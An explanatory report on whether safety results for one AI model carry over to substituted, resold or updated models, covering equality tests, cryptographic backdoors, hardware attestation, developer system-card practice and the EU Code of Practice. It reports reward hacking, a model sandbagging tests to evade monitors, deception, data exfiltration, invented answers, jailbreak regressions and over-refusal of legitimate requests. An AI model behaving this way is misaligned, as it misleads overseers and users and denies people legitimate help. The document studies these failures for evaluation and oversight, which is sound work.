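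On a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8%, while all three resellers' versions scored about 37%. Safety results also differed. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini model's harmfulness score was 0.90 and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so someone who had tested Gemini through a reseller would have underestimated how easy the official model was to misuse. Under another jailbreak, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, twice the official version's score.

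The study also ran both methods on endpoints whose model was known. Fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and model equality testing missed 18.67%. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by probing the limits of their knowledge. It missed 13 of the 240 possible swaps among 16 models, and in all 13 the model served was an upgrade on the one claimed. This test could therefore miss a vendor's unannounced switch to an "improved" model.

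### What a pass allows the insurer to reuse

Passing an equality test supports reusing more old results than equal benchmark scores do. If two models give each response to a prompt equally often, any result measured on that prompt carries over, whether it concerns accuracy, flattery or refusal. But this holds only for the kind of prompt sampled. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on competition mathematics but failed on two sets of harmful requests. An insurer that wants to reuse its jailbreak results therefore has to include its own attack prompts in the sample.

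The strength of the evidence from a pass also depends on the test's power, the share of altered models it flags. Suppose 200 of 1,000 hosts serve an altered model, and the test wrongly flags 5% of honest hosts. If its power is 77.4%, about 45 altered models and 760 honest ones would pass, so the chance that a passing host serves an altered model would be 5.6%. If the altered model were an 8-bit copy that the test flagged only 5% of the time, that chance would be 20%, the same as before the test.

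The distance can also be zero when the models differ. Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions in one response. The original answers yes to both half the time and no to both the other half, while the host answers yes then no half the time and no then yes the other half. At each position, both models say yes half the time, so the distance is zero, even though they never give the same pair of answers.

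Finally, a pass shows only how the service behaved on the day of the test. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a measurement of a hosted model is specific to a particular host, model, task and time. Repeating a check can be cheap. *Forty Questions* tested 104 endpoints for $7.20 in total. It did this partly by comparing each host with others that offered the same model, which a customer can do without running the original weights.

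### Differences that no amount of querying can find

More samples make an equality test more powerful, but they can't rule out a deliberately hidden difference. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, for example by approving or rejecting loan applications.

The proof uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A dishonest supplier adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier works exactly as before.

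The supplier can slightly alter any loan application so that it carries a valid signature and gets approved. Without the key, a bank can't feasibly find even one input on which the classifier differs from the honest version, even with longer testing, because finding one would require forging a signature.

The theorem assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. In this construction, someone who could read the classifier's code might notice the checker but still couldn't trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who can see all the weights, but only for particular simple types of network.

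The theorem means that an insurer can't establish from queries alone that a host it distrusts is serving the model the insurer tested. The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage, and it doesn't show that any host has sabotaged a model. An honest host that quantises a model has no reason to hide the effects behind a secret key.

### Checking the weights directly

The insurer can also check which weights the host has loaded. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes it. If the hash of the host's weights matches that of the file the insurer tested, the weights are the same. The insurer still needs a reason to believe the hash the host reports.

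Hardware attestation lets a customer check which weights a host has loaded. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the host can't secretly change. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the server hashes the weights once at startup. The hardware signs the hash together with a fresh number supplied by the customer, so the host can't reuse an old signed statement. The customer then compares the hash with the expected one. The design also ties each response to the system prompt that produced it.

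This can work even when the vendor keeps its weights secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an auditor program that tests a model inside a trusted execution environment and issues a certificate linking the scores to a hash of the model's weights. One suggested use is testing resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. A customer could then confirm that the model it is using has the same hash as the one tested. A matching hash supports reuse more directly than an equality test does, because it doesn't depend on which prompts the customer sampled.

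Cai and colleagues found that the sealed environment reduced the text a small Llama model produced per second by about 3% with 64 requests at once and about 15% with a single request. The larger obstacle is that the host has to install suitable hardware and agree to provide attestations. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

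A host can also prove that it ran a particular model without trusted hardware, by using a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't reveal the weights. But the most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* identifies takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to read the prompt. The proof also covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and that version can differ from the one the host actually runs. Repeating the computation independently takes less computation than producing a proof, but the checker needs the weights, the prompt and the random seed, and customers of a closed model don't have the weights.

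A matching hash shows only that the weights are the same. The insurer's results could still change if the host compressed the KV cache or removed a filter, unless the attestation also covered the serving software and its settings. When a vendor replaces a model with a new version, the hash will differ even if the two models are very similar, so attestation can show that the model has changed but not whether the old results still hold.

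## When developers reuse their own results: Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's addenda

The insurer can see from a changed hash that a model is different, but only the developer knows how it changed the model. Developers therefore know more than customers when deciding which old tests still count, a decision they face with almost every release. Anthropic faced it in August 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1, an update to the three-month-old Claude Opus 4.

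### The "notably more capable" rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of commitments on testing for catastrophic risks and guarding against them. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the rule then in force. A new model needed comprehensive safety evaluations if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through them, which could happen in two ways:

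- It did much better on automated tests in risky subjects, by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work to draw out capabilities had accumulated.

Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" for any other model. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Its gains on the automated tests were small, and too little time had passed since Opus 4.

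The rule measured change from the last fully tested model, so that small steps couldn't add up unnoticed. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. No release would reach the fourfold limit if it were compared only with its predecessor. Measured from the last fully tested model, however, the third release stands at 1.5³, or about 3.4 times, and the fourth at 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 times, so the fourth needs a full evaluation. For the same reason, a customer that carries results through several updates needs to compare each update with the last model that was fully tested.

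But the rule covered only capability and the amount of work done, not whether the new model refused fewer harmful requests or misled users more often. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users could have stayed below both limits.

### The argument from inability

The rule rests on an argument from inability:

1. The old model could not do a dangerous task, even when testers tried hard to get it to.
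2. The new model is no better at the skills the task requires.
3. So the new model probably can't do it either.

This argument is sound for capabilities. In the standard model of a capability, P = σ(a(θ − b)), the chance of success P can't rise unless the ability θ does. The argument also works for a slightly better model if the old one failed by a wide margin, because a small rise in θ then adds little to P. With a = 1, a model whose ability is four units below the difficulty b succeeds 1.8% of the time, and half a unit more ability raises that to 2.9%. For a model only half a unit below, the same gain raises the success rate from 38% to 50%.

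The same reasoning fails for refusals. Suppose the old model refused to write a fake accident report. It could have written one and refused only because of its post-training, so a new model that is no more capable may still write it. The reasoning also fails for honesty, because both models are capable of either admitting that a document is missing or inventing its contents.

A jailbreak can't make a model do something it lacks the skill to do, such as produce a working weapon design. But any current model can easily forge letters and write misleading advice to claimants, so the argument from inability doesn't cover the misuse the insurer worries about most.

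The first step can also be weaker than it looks, because an old result that a model "could not" do something may show only that it did not do so in the test. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, warns that its capability results are a lower bound, because different prompts, more fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

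### What Anthropic tested anyway

Anthropic ran a shorter set of automated tests on Opus 4.1, although its policy did not require it. The model solved 18 of 35 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4. It solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard software problems (44%), up from 16.6. This was not far below the 50% threshold, so the new measurement was worth having. On a task to speed up the training of a language model, the average best speed-up fell slightly, from 2.99 to 2.84 times, against a threshold of four.

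In its tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic skipped the expensive work, running no sessions with expert adversarial testers and no trials measuring how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. It also didn't ask its government partners to test the model before release, and said that outside assessments of Opus 4 "remain relevant" to the new model's capabilities and risk profile. The argument from inability supports the claim about capabilities, but it is not enough to support the claim about the risk profile, which also depends on what the model is willing to do.

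Anthropic also expected similar behaviour because it had built Opus 4.1 in a way that should largely preserve it. It didn't explain how, so customers can't assess this reason. To check, it had an auditor based on Claude Opus 4 hold 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, mostly in extreme scenarios. Cooperation with serious misuse fell by about 25%. In separate tests with single harmful requests in English, the share of responses that were not harmless fell from 2.73% to 1.24%. Anthropic found similar results for the two models on prompt injection, child safety and bias.

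One problem, reward hacking, got slightly worse. A model reward hacks when it satisfies the letter of a task but misses its purpose, for example by writing code that just prints the expected answer. Anthropic measured reward hacking in six ways.

| Reward hacking rate | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that invite cheating, judged by a monitor | 9% | 12% |
| The same kind of tasks, judged by hidden tests | 13% | 14% |
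| Impossible tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 19% | 18% |
| First training environment | 15% | 10% |
| Second training environment | 2% | 3% |

Each column adds up to 109, so the two models have the same average. Opus 4.1 still did worse on four of the six measures, and Anthropic thought it might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use. The changes are small, and some could be chance, but comparing only the averages would have hidden them.

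The retest also exposed an error in Anthropic's May report, which said that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of the impossible tasks when told not to. The correct figure was 19%. Anyone who compared the 18% for Opus 4.1 with the published 5% would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was much worse. A customer who reused the May result for Opus 4.1 would have relied on the wrong figure.

### The same safeguards, different results

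For some updates, OpenAI publishes an addendum, a shorter supplement to an existing system card. It did so for GPT-5.1, released on November 12, 2025, and GPT-5.2, released on December 11. Each release included a quick "Instant" model and a "Thinking" model that reasons before answering. Both addenda describe OpenAI's safety mitigations, meaning its safety training and the protections around the model, as "largely the same" as before. But OpenAI reran its tests on the new models, and the results changed considerably.

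| Share of acceptable responses | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant: known jailbreaks | 85.0% → 97.6% | 97.6% → 87.8% |
| Instant: hate | 80.6% → 89.7% | 89.7% → 80.2% |
| Instant: harassment | 74.5% → 83.6% | 83.6% → 77.0% |
| Instant: mental health | 94.4% → 88.3% | 88.3% → 99.5% |
| Instant: emotional reliance | 98.6% → 94.5% | 94.5% → 93.8% |
| Thinking: known jailbreaks | 97.4% → 96.7% | 95.9% → 97.5% |
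| Thinking: hate | 88.3% → 83.9% | 82.4% → 92.3% |
| Thinking: harassment | 81.5% → 74.7% | 74.9% → 85.9% |
| Thinking: mental health | 46.6% → 68.4% | 68.4% → 91.5% |
| Thinking: emotional reliance | 81.2% → 78.5% | 78.5% → 95.5% |

The first column of results comes from the OpenAI addendum on GPT-5.1, and its figures for GPT-5 Instant are for the October 3 version. The second comes from OpenAI's update on GPT-5.2. On hate and harassment, the Instant model improved and then fell back, while the Thinking model got worse and then recovered. Nobody could have predicted these changes from a statement that the mitigations were largely the same. Most of these tests use deliberately hard cases, so the scores don't reflect ordinary use. OpenAI also gave no margins of error, and the smallest changes may be noise.

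The fall in jailbreak resistance is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.1 Instant failed 2.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 Instant 12.2%, about five times as often. OpenAI attributed some of the failures to its automated grader and the rest to what appeared to be a real regression on requests for help with illicit activities. It summarized the disallowed-content tests by saying that the new models generally performed as well as their predecessors or better.

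GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.7% on resisting prompt injections hidden in simulated emails, up from 57.5%. But the test attacks came from the same data OpenAI had used for training, so OpenAI cautions that the score doesn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.1 Thinking on one measure of honesty and worse on another. In early live tests, OpenAI's monitors classed 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. In another test, OpenAI asked questions about charts after removing the images. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 88.8%. With looser formats, the rate rose from 34.1% to 54%. OpenAI attributed the increase to the new model putting more weight on following the formatting instruction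 than on reporting that the image was missing.

An insurer could easily run into this if its software sends the assistant a photograph of a damaged car and asks for the repair cost as a number only. If the upload fails, the new model might be much more likely than the old one to invent a figure, even though it deceives users less often overall.

### Running past tasks through the new model

OpenAI also reuses old inputs without relying on the old answers. It calls the method deployment simulation, and describes using it to compare GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol in the OpenAI card for Astra:

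1. Take tasks that people at OpenAI had already given to Codex, its coding agent.
2. Have the new model carry them out in a simulation.
3. Label what it does for misaligned behaviour, such as ignoring instructions or concealing uncertainty, and grade how serious each case is.
4. Compare the results with those of the previous model on the same tasks.

Across 50,319 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 flags for more serious behaviour and GPT-6 Sol received 42. If the true rates were equal and the flags independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.67% of tasks to 14.80%, but flags for exfiltration (moving data out without authorisation) increased.

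GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 4.76% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task in which any of the models showed such signs, serious flags still fell by about 37%, almost the same as before. OpenAI still treats the results mainly as evidence about its own internal use, because outside customers give the model different work.

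The insurer could do something similar with stored customer conversations by cutting each one off before a reply, having the new model write that reply, and comparing it with the original. This would test the questions its customers ask, and the insurer wouldn't need to guess which behaviours the vendor had changed. But it would be much weaker than OpenAI's version at finding rare problems. At the rates OpenAI found, 1,000 tasks would produce about one serious flag for each model, far too few to tell the models apart.

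A stored conversation also contains the old model's earlier replies. The new model might have replied differently, and nobody knows how the customer would then have responded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes tests of mental health and self-harm that address this problem by having a simulated user respond to whatever the model writes. These tests showed GPT-5.6 Sol's decline on self-harm, and OpenAI said it would keep monitoring to find out why its live tests had not.

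### What OpenAI carried over to its autumn 2026 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI placed both models at the same levels as their GPT-5.6 predecessors and gave them the same safeguards.

For Luna, OpenAI also used the argument from inability. It skipped the tests for Critical biological capability because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for High capability, and GPT-5.6 Sol had missed all four Critical thresholds. This argument is weakened by the fact that the two sets of tests measure different skills. The High tests mostly concern solving problems in laboratory work, while the Critical tests include predicting how proteins and viruses behave. OpenAI's own results also show that a stronger model can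 do worse on a particular test. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the four Critical tests, although the gap on one of them was tiny. Still, OpenAI's conclusion is probably right, because Luna would have to beat GPT-5.6 Sol clearly to cross any of the Critical thresholds.

OpenAI did not apply this reasoning to behaviour. It retested both models for refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection and honesty, and the jailbreak results show why retesting was necessary.

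| Attacks refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Severe violence | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Luna is less capable than GPT-6 Sol at cyberattacks, but it refused more of the jailbreak attempts that asked for help with them. It refused fewer of the jailbreak attempts in biology than Sol did. The insurer could not have inferred which model was harder to jailbreak from knowing which was more capable. OpenAI notes that Luna's resistance to jailbreaks may come partly from refusing too many requests, including legitimate ones.

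The low scores for GPT-5.6 Sol need careful interpretation. OpenAI made these attacks with models it had instructed to break earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. Similarly, if a customer's collection of old jailbreaks contains only attacks that worked on the old model, that model scores zero and almost any replacement looks better. To reduce a related problem, OpenAI took half the attacks from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

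Astra also had weaknesses that the old attacks did not reveal. When OpenAI tested Astra and its safeguards against previously known jailbreaks, it found no material regressions. It then searched for new methods, found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and added protections against them. One automated part of this testing took an estimated 200,000 processor-hours, which few customers could afford.

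Some of GPT-6 Sol's and Luna's results got worse. On cybersecurity conversations drawn from real use, the share of safe responses fell from 98.3% to 95.7% for Sol and from 98.6% to 95.1% for Luna. OpenAI called these regressions modest and said other safeguards would still apply.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for the three releases that followed. The first covers the versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT's ordinary chat in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* reports that the models behind the Work and Codex features did not change. OpenAI claimed that the new version resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly those spread over several messages. That comparison doesn't help a customer who had tested the September version of GPT-6 Sol, because it doesn't show what changed between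 September and October.

The second document covers the Luna update of October 29, and the third covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra. OpenAI reported new results for Terra on prompt injection, staying within scope and admitting limitations. On prompts chosen to cause mistakes, GPT-6.1 Terra had an error rate of 16.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

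Carrying over a safeguard is less risky than carrying over a clean test result. If Terra doesn't need all of Astra's protections, keeping them causes some inconvenience and uses extra computing power, whereas skipping a test can leave a weakness undiscovered. But a safeguard that worked on one model may work less well on another. A filter that detects a harmful answer in Astra's wording could miss the same answer in different words, so the safeguard still needs testing with Terra.

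### Objections and the developers' reasons

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026) that changes in method make many of OpenAI's measurements incompatible with those in its past system cards. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores from different cards directly, because its policies, graders and test sets change.

The addenda for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 show how misleading such a comparison can be. On sexual content involving minors, OpenAI reported a score of 90.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking in November. In December, it reported 93.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 97.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A customer who compared the November score for GPT-5.1 with the December score for GPT-5.2 would see an improvement of 6.9 points, but about half of that came from the change in GPT-5.1's score. OpenAI says its comparisons use the latest versions of older models and that scores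 vary somewhat between runs. A customer should therefore compare only figures from the same document.

OpenAI has a good reason for replacing tests, since a test loses its value once every recent model gets nearly full marks. For that reason, in September 2026 it dropped two sets of prompt injection tests that it had used as recently as August. It could make old and new results easier to connect by running the old and new tests together for one release.

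Anthropic relied on automated tests because they are quick and repeatable, while the tests it skipped need human participants. This was reasonable for a small update, and the automated tests did find both the improvement in refusals and the slight rise in cheating. But they were better suited to detecting large shifts in known behaviours than to finding new kinds of failure, where human testers would have been most useful.

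Outsiders may not fill the gap. Mowshowitz's review of GPT-5.2, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, describes a muted public reaction, attributes it to fatigue with new models, and says people knew less about this model than they had about earlier ones at the same point after release. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI run their detailed tests on each other's models. This would also help customers who change vendors, since each company now mostly tests only its own models.

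## The European Union's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which old results still applied to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-6 Luna. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, sets conditions for that decision. A developer whose new model meets these conditions can rely partly on its safety assessment of an older model and skip some of the usual work, including tests by independent outsiders.

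### Who signs the Code, and its legal standing

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, which came out on July 10, 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* links to the official text and lists the signatories, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

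Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the rule in Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter. That chapter covers only models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Signatories must always consider four systemic risks:

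- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of human control over the model

Before releasing a model, a signatory carries out a full assessment. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds protections if they aren't. It then reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

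The Code creates no duties beyond those in the AI Act, which apply whether or not a developer signs. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, though this isn't conclusive proof, while other developers must do so another way. In the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. That period ended on August 2, 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on these models with fines. A developer that wrongly skips part of an assessment may now be fined. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

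### Choosing the model to compare with

The older model in the comparison is the "safe reference model". It has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer has completed a full assessment of it, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication qualifies without any of this.
2. The developer has "sufficient visibility" into the model, including its design, abilities, tendencies and safety protections.
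3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models means that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, could serve as a reference even if Anthropic never assessed it under the Code. The exception matters less as time passes, because a new model can't be noticeably more capable than its reference. By late 2026, a reference from early 2025 is useful mainly for small, cheap models.

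A developer might also want to chain comparisons, using model A as the reference for model B and later model B as the reference for model C. The Code doesn't expressly rule this out, but its wording suggests that model B wouldn't qualify. A reference model must have completed a full assessment, and the Code describes models with "similarly safe or safer" status as having "exempted and/or reduced" parts of that assessment. Chains would also allow small increases in capability to add up unnoticed, a problem that Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided.

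A reference can also lose its status, for example because an incident shows that it was more dangerous than its developer believed. The developer then has six months either to find another suitable reference for each model that depended on it, or to complete the work it had skipped. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1, so a vendor could replace a model before finishing that work. Other duties continue in the meantime. The Code gives a serious incident involving the reference as an example of a reason to update the dependent model's report. If the dependent model's risks turn out to be unacceptable, the developer has to restrict or withdraw it, or add protections.

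### Comparing the new model

The new model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which that risk could lead to harm.
2. On relevant, up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks", which are quick standard tests, the new model scores no higher than the reference on any of them, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
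3. The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or protections that it could reasonably foresee materially raising the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The first condition would exclude a model that can operate a computer if its reference model could only write text, because the new model could carry out an attack that the reference could only describe. All three conditions apply to each risk separately, so a new model might qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for the risk of cyberattacks. The developer would then have to do the full work for that second risk.

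The Code does not give a figure for a negligible margin of error, and the choice matters a good deal. Suppose the reference and the new model each score 70% on a test of 200 questions. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the true difference then runs from about nine points below zero to nine points above it. The new model could be considerably more capable than the reference despite having the same score, and narrowing the interval to two points either way would take about 4,000 questions.

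Allowing no margin would be impractical. If two models had the same ability, each would have about an even chance of scoring higher on any one test. Across five independent tests, the new model would have only about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of never scoring higher than the old one, so almost every equally capable model would fail.

The Code partly deals with this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. The margin applies to the benchmark comparison, the judgement about known differences, and the developer's visibility into the reference model. In the example above, a cautious developer would treat the new model as nine points better and ask whether a gain of that size would make an attack easier. If it might, the developer needs a longer test or a full assessment.

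### What the developer can skip

Under the Code, a developer normally has to find qualified independent evaluators to test a model before release, but not for a risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer. For that risk, the developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, or to a version with fewer protections, after release.

Developers usually have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but not if a model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk they identified. They also don't have to publish a summary of the report on a similarly safe or safer model. They still have to send the AI Office the full report, including a justification of how both that model and the one it was compared with met the conditions.

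The Code is less clear about the developer's own tests. It expressly lifts only one evaluation duty in Appendix 3, the one on external testing, but its reference to "reduced" parts suggests that developers may shorten others. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would allow "lighter-touch evaluations" of similarly safe or safer models. The Code uses that phrase for quick checks that need not meet the standards in Appendix 3, which include tests of safety protections under attack. METR notes that its template may not fully follow the Code, and a developer that read the template as permission to skip those tests would be taking a risk.

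Measure 7.6 covers changes to a model that already has a report. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. One example in the Code is further post-training that materially changes the model's abilities or tendencies. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must complete the full assessment and the updated report before the changed model reaches the market.

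This duty would cover updates that keep the same model name, as the GPT-4 and GPT-4o updates did. But it depends on the developer recognising that the change is material. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so a developer in the same position could have released it without seeing any reason for a new assessment. Measure 7.6 also might not have applied because extreme flattery isn't necessarily a systemic risk.

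### Two hypothetical replacements

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a large model and wants to use it as the reference for two others. One is smaller and weaker. The other is as capable as the reference, but the developer has redone its post-training so that it refuses fewer legitimate requests. The risk being considered is that the models could help with cyberattacks.

Let J be the share of dangerous requests that a determined attacker can get a model to attempt, and C the share of those attempts in which the model gives help that works. The attacker then gets working help on J · C of the requests. The figures below are invented.

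| Model | Attempts the request (J) | Gives working help (C) | Attacker succeeds (J · C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Smaller model | 4% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Retrained model | 10% | 60% | 6.0% |

The smaller model is easier to jailbreak than the reference, but it is less capable of helping an attacker. It would become the more dangerous of the two only if J rose above 8%. This argument from inability is a sound reason for a lighter assessment as long as the gap in capability is wide. It would be weaker if the developer published the smaller model's weights, since users could then train away its refusals and push J towards 100%. The attacker would then succeed on up to 15% of requests, compared with 1.2% for the reference. The Code treats release strategy and the removal of guardrails as possible sources of risk, so the developer would have to consider this under the conditions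 on new scenarios and known differences.

The retrained model meets the benchmark condition because its capability scores exactly match those of the reference model. Yet the attacker succeeds five times as often. Capability tests don't detect this increase because they measure C, and the increase comes entirely from J.

Adding a jailbreak test to the benchmarks wouldn't necessarily help, because the condition requires scores "lower than or equal to" those of the reference model. This makes sense for tests of dangerous skills, and METR interprets the condition in its template as referring to capability benchmarks. But on a test that counts the attacks a model refuses, a lower score is worse, so the condition, read literally, would allow a model whose score had dropped from 98% to 90%.

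The retrained model is more likely to fail the condition on known differences, because that condition covers tendencies and safety protections as well as abilities. The developer deliberately reduced refusals, so it could reasonably foresee that the model would comply with some dangerous requests. It should not claim "similarly safe or safer" status for cyberattacks unless further tests show that the model's resistance has not weakened.

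The condition works less well when the developer has no reason to expect a change. It covers only *known* differences, so a developer that tests less can find it easier to meet. For example, OpenAI considered the safety mitigations for GPT-5.2 Instant largely unchanged. If it had relied on that view and not retested the model, it would not have known of any drop in jailbreak resistance.

Appendix 3.3 partly closes this gap. It requires developers to test how well their safety protections work, including against jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. The more a developer's case for safety depends on those protections, the more thorough the testing must be. A developer who argues that the smaller model can't do much harm could justify a modest jailbreak test, but the retrained model needs thorough testing because it is safe only if it refuses harmful requests. If those tests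 reveal a serious drop in resistance, the developer knows about the difference and the model no longer qualifies.

But the Code doesn't require the developer to run the same attacks on both models, and without that comparison it is hard to tell whether the new model is less resistant. The developer also decides how much testing is appropriate, and the status removes the outside evaluators who might disagree. For any risk where safety depends on refusals, a developer should run the same attacks on both models before claiming the status for a retrained model.

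### Why a vendor's assurance isn't enough

The Code assumes that a signatory has sufficient visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the signatory has all the information it would need to do a full assessment itself, including the model's weights. Anthropic's system card would not normally give OpenAI enough information to use a Claude model as its reference. Even downloadable weights might not be enough, because they don't show how the developer trained the model.

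The insurer has much less evidence, only the account manager's phrase "broadly equivalent or improved". If "improved" means better at tasks relevant to one of the four risks, the phrase is a reason to think that the new model fails the benchmark condition.

The insurer can't claim "similarly safe or safer" status, because the chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, not to their customers. But the visibility condition is still a useful standard for the insurer. The Code requires even a leading AI developer to have detailed knowledge of the reference model before relying on such a comparison, and the insurer has no better grounds for relying on one without that knowledge.

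If a vendor uses the rule, its customers may find out less than usual, because the vendor doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. The insurer can still ask whether the vendor claimed that the replacement is "similarly safe or safer", for which risks and against which reference model. The answers would only help the insurer assess systemic risks. A model could be similarly safe on biological weapons and still be more likely to write a fake accident report or mislead a claimant about a deadline.

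### The argument from proportionality

The legal basis for the rule is proportionality. The AI Act requires measures under the Code to be proportionate to the risks. Under the Code's introduction, developers therefore "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" to a model's risks.

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the idea with Anthropic's three model sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and gives the two smaller models similar protections, it should spend most of its effort on Opus. Campos founded SaferAI, which works on AI risk management and rates developers' safety policies, so the argument comes from outside the companies that would save money on testing.

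The possible savings are large. Three models with four risks each require twelve external evaluations, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If the two smaller models qualify on every risk, only four remain. Qualified evaluators are also scarce enough that the Code makes allowance for developers that search for one without success. Skipping evaluations of the weaker models would give evaluators more time for the most capable one.

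Proportionality is a good reason to accept more uncertainty about a model that could do little harm, such as the smaller model. The argument is weak for the retrained model, because it can do as much harm as the reference and the property that kept the reference safe may have changed. Proportionality also doesn't make an old result more accurate for a new model, and the Code limits reuse to assessments that are "still appropriate".

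By the same reasoning, the insurer could test a mail-sorting assistant lightly after a change of model, since a mistake would do little harm. An assistant that advises claimants on their rights could do more harm, so the insurer would need stronger evidence before reusing an old result.

### Use of the rule so far

No signatory appears to have said publicly that it has used the rule. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a developer sends its justification to the AI Office and doesn't have to publish a summary.

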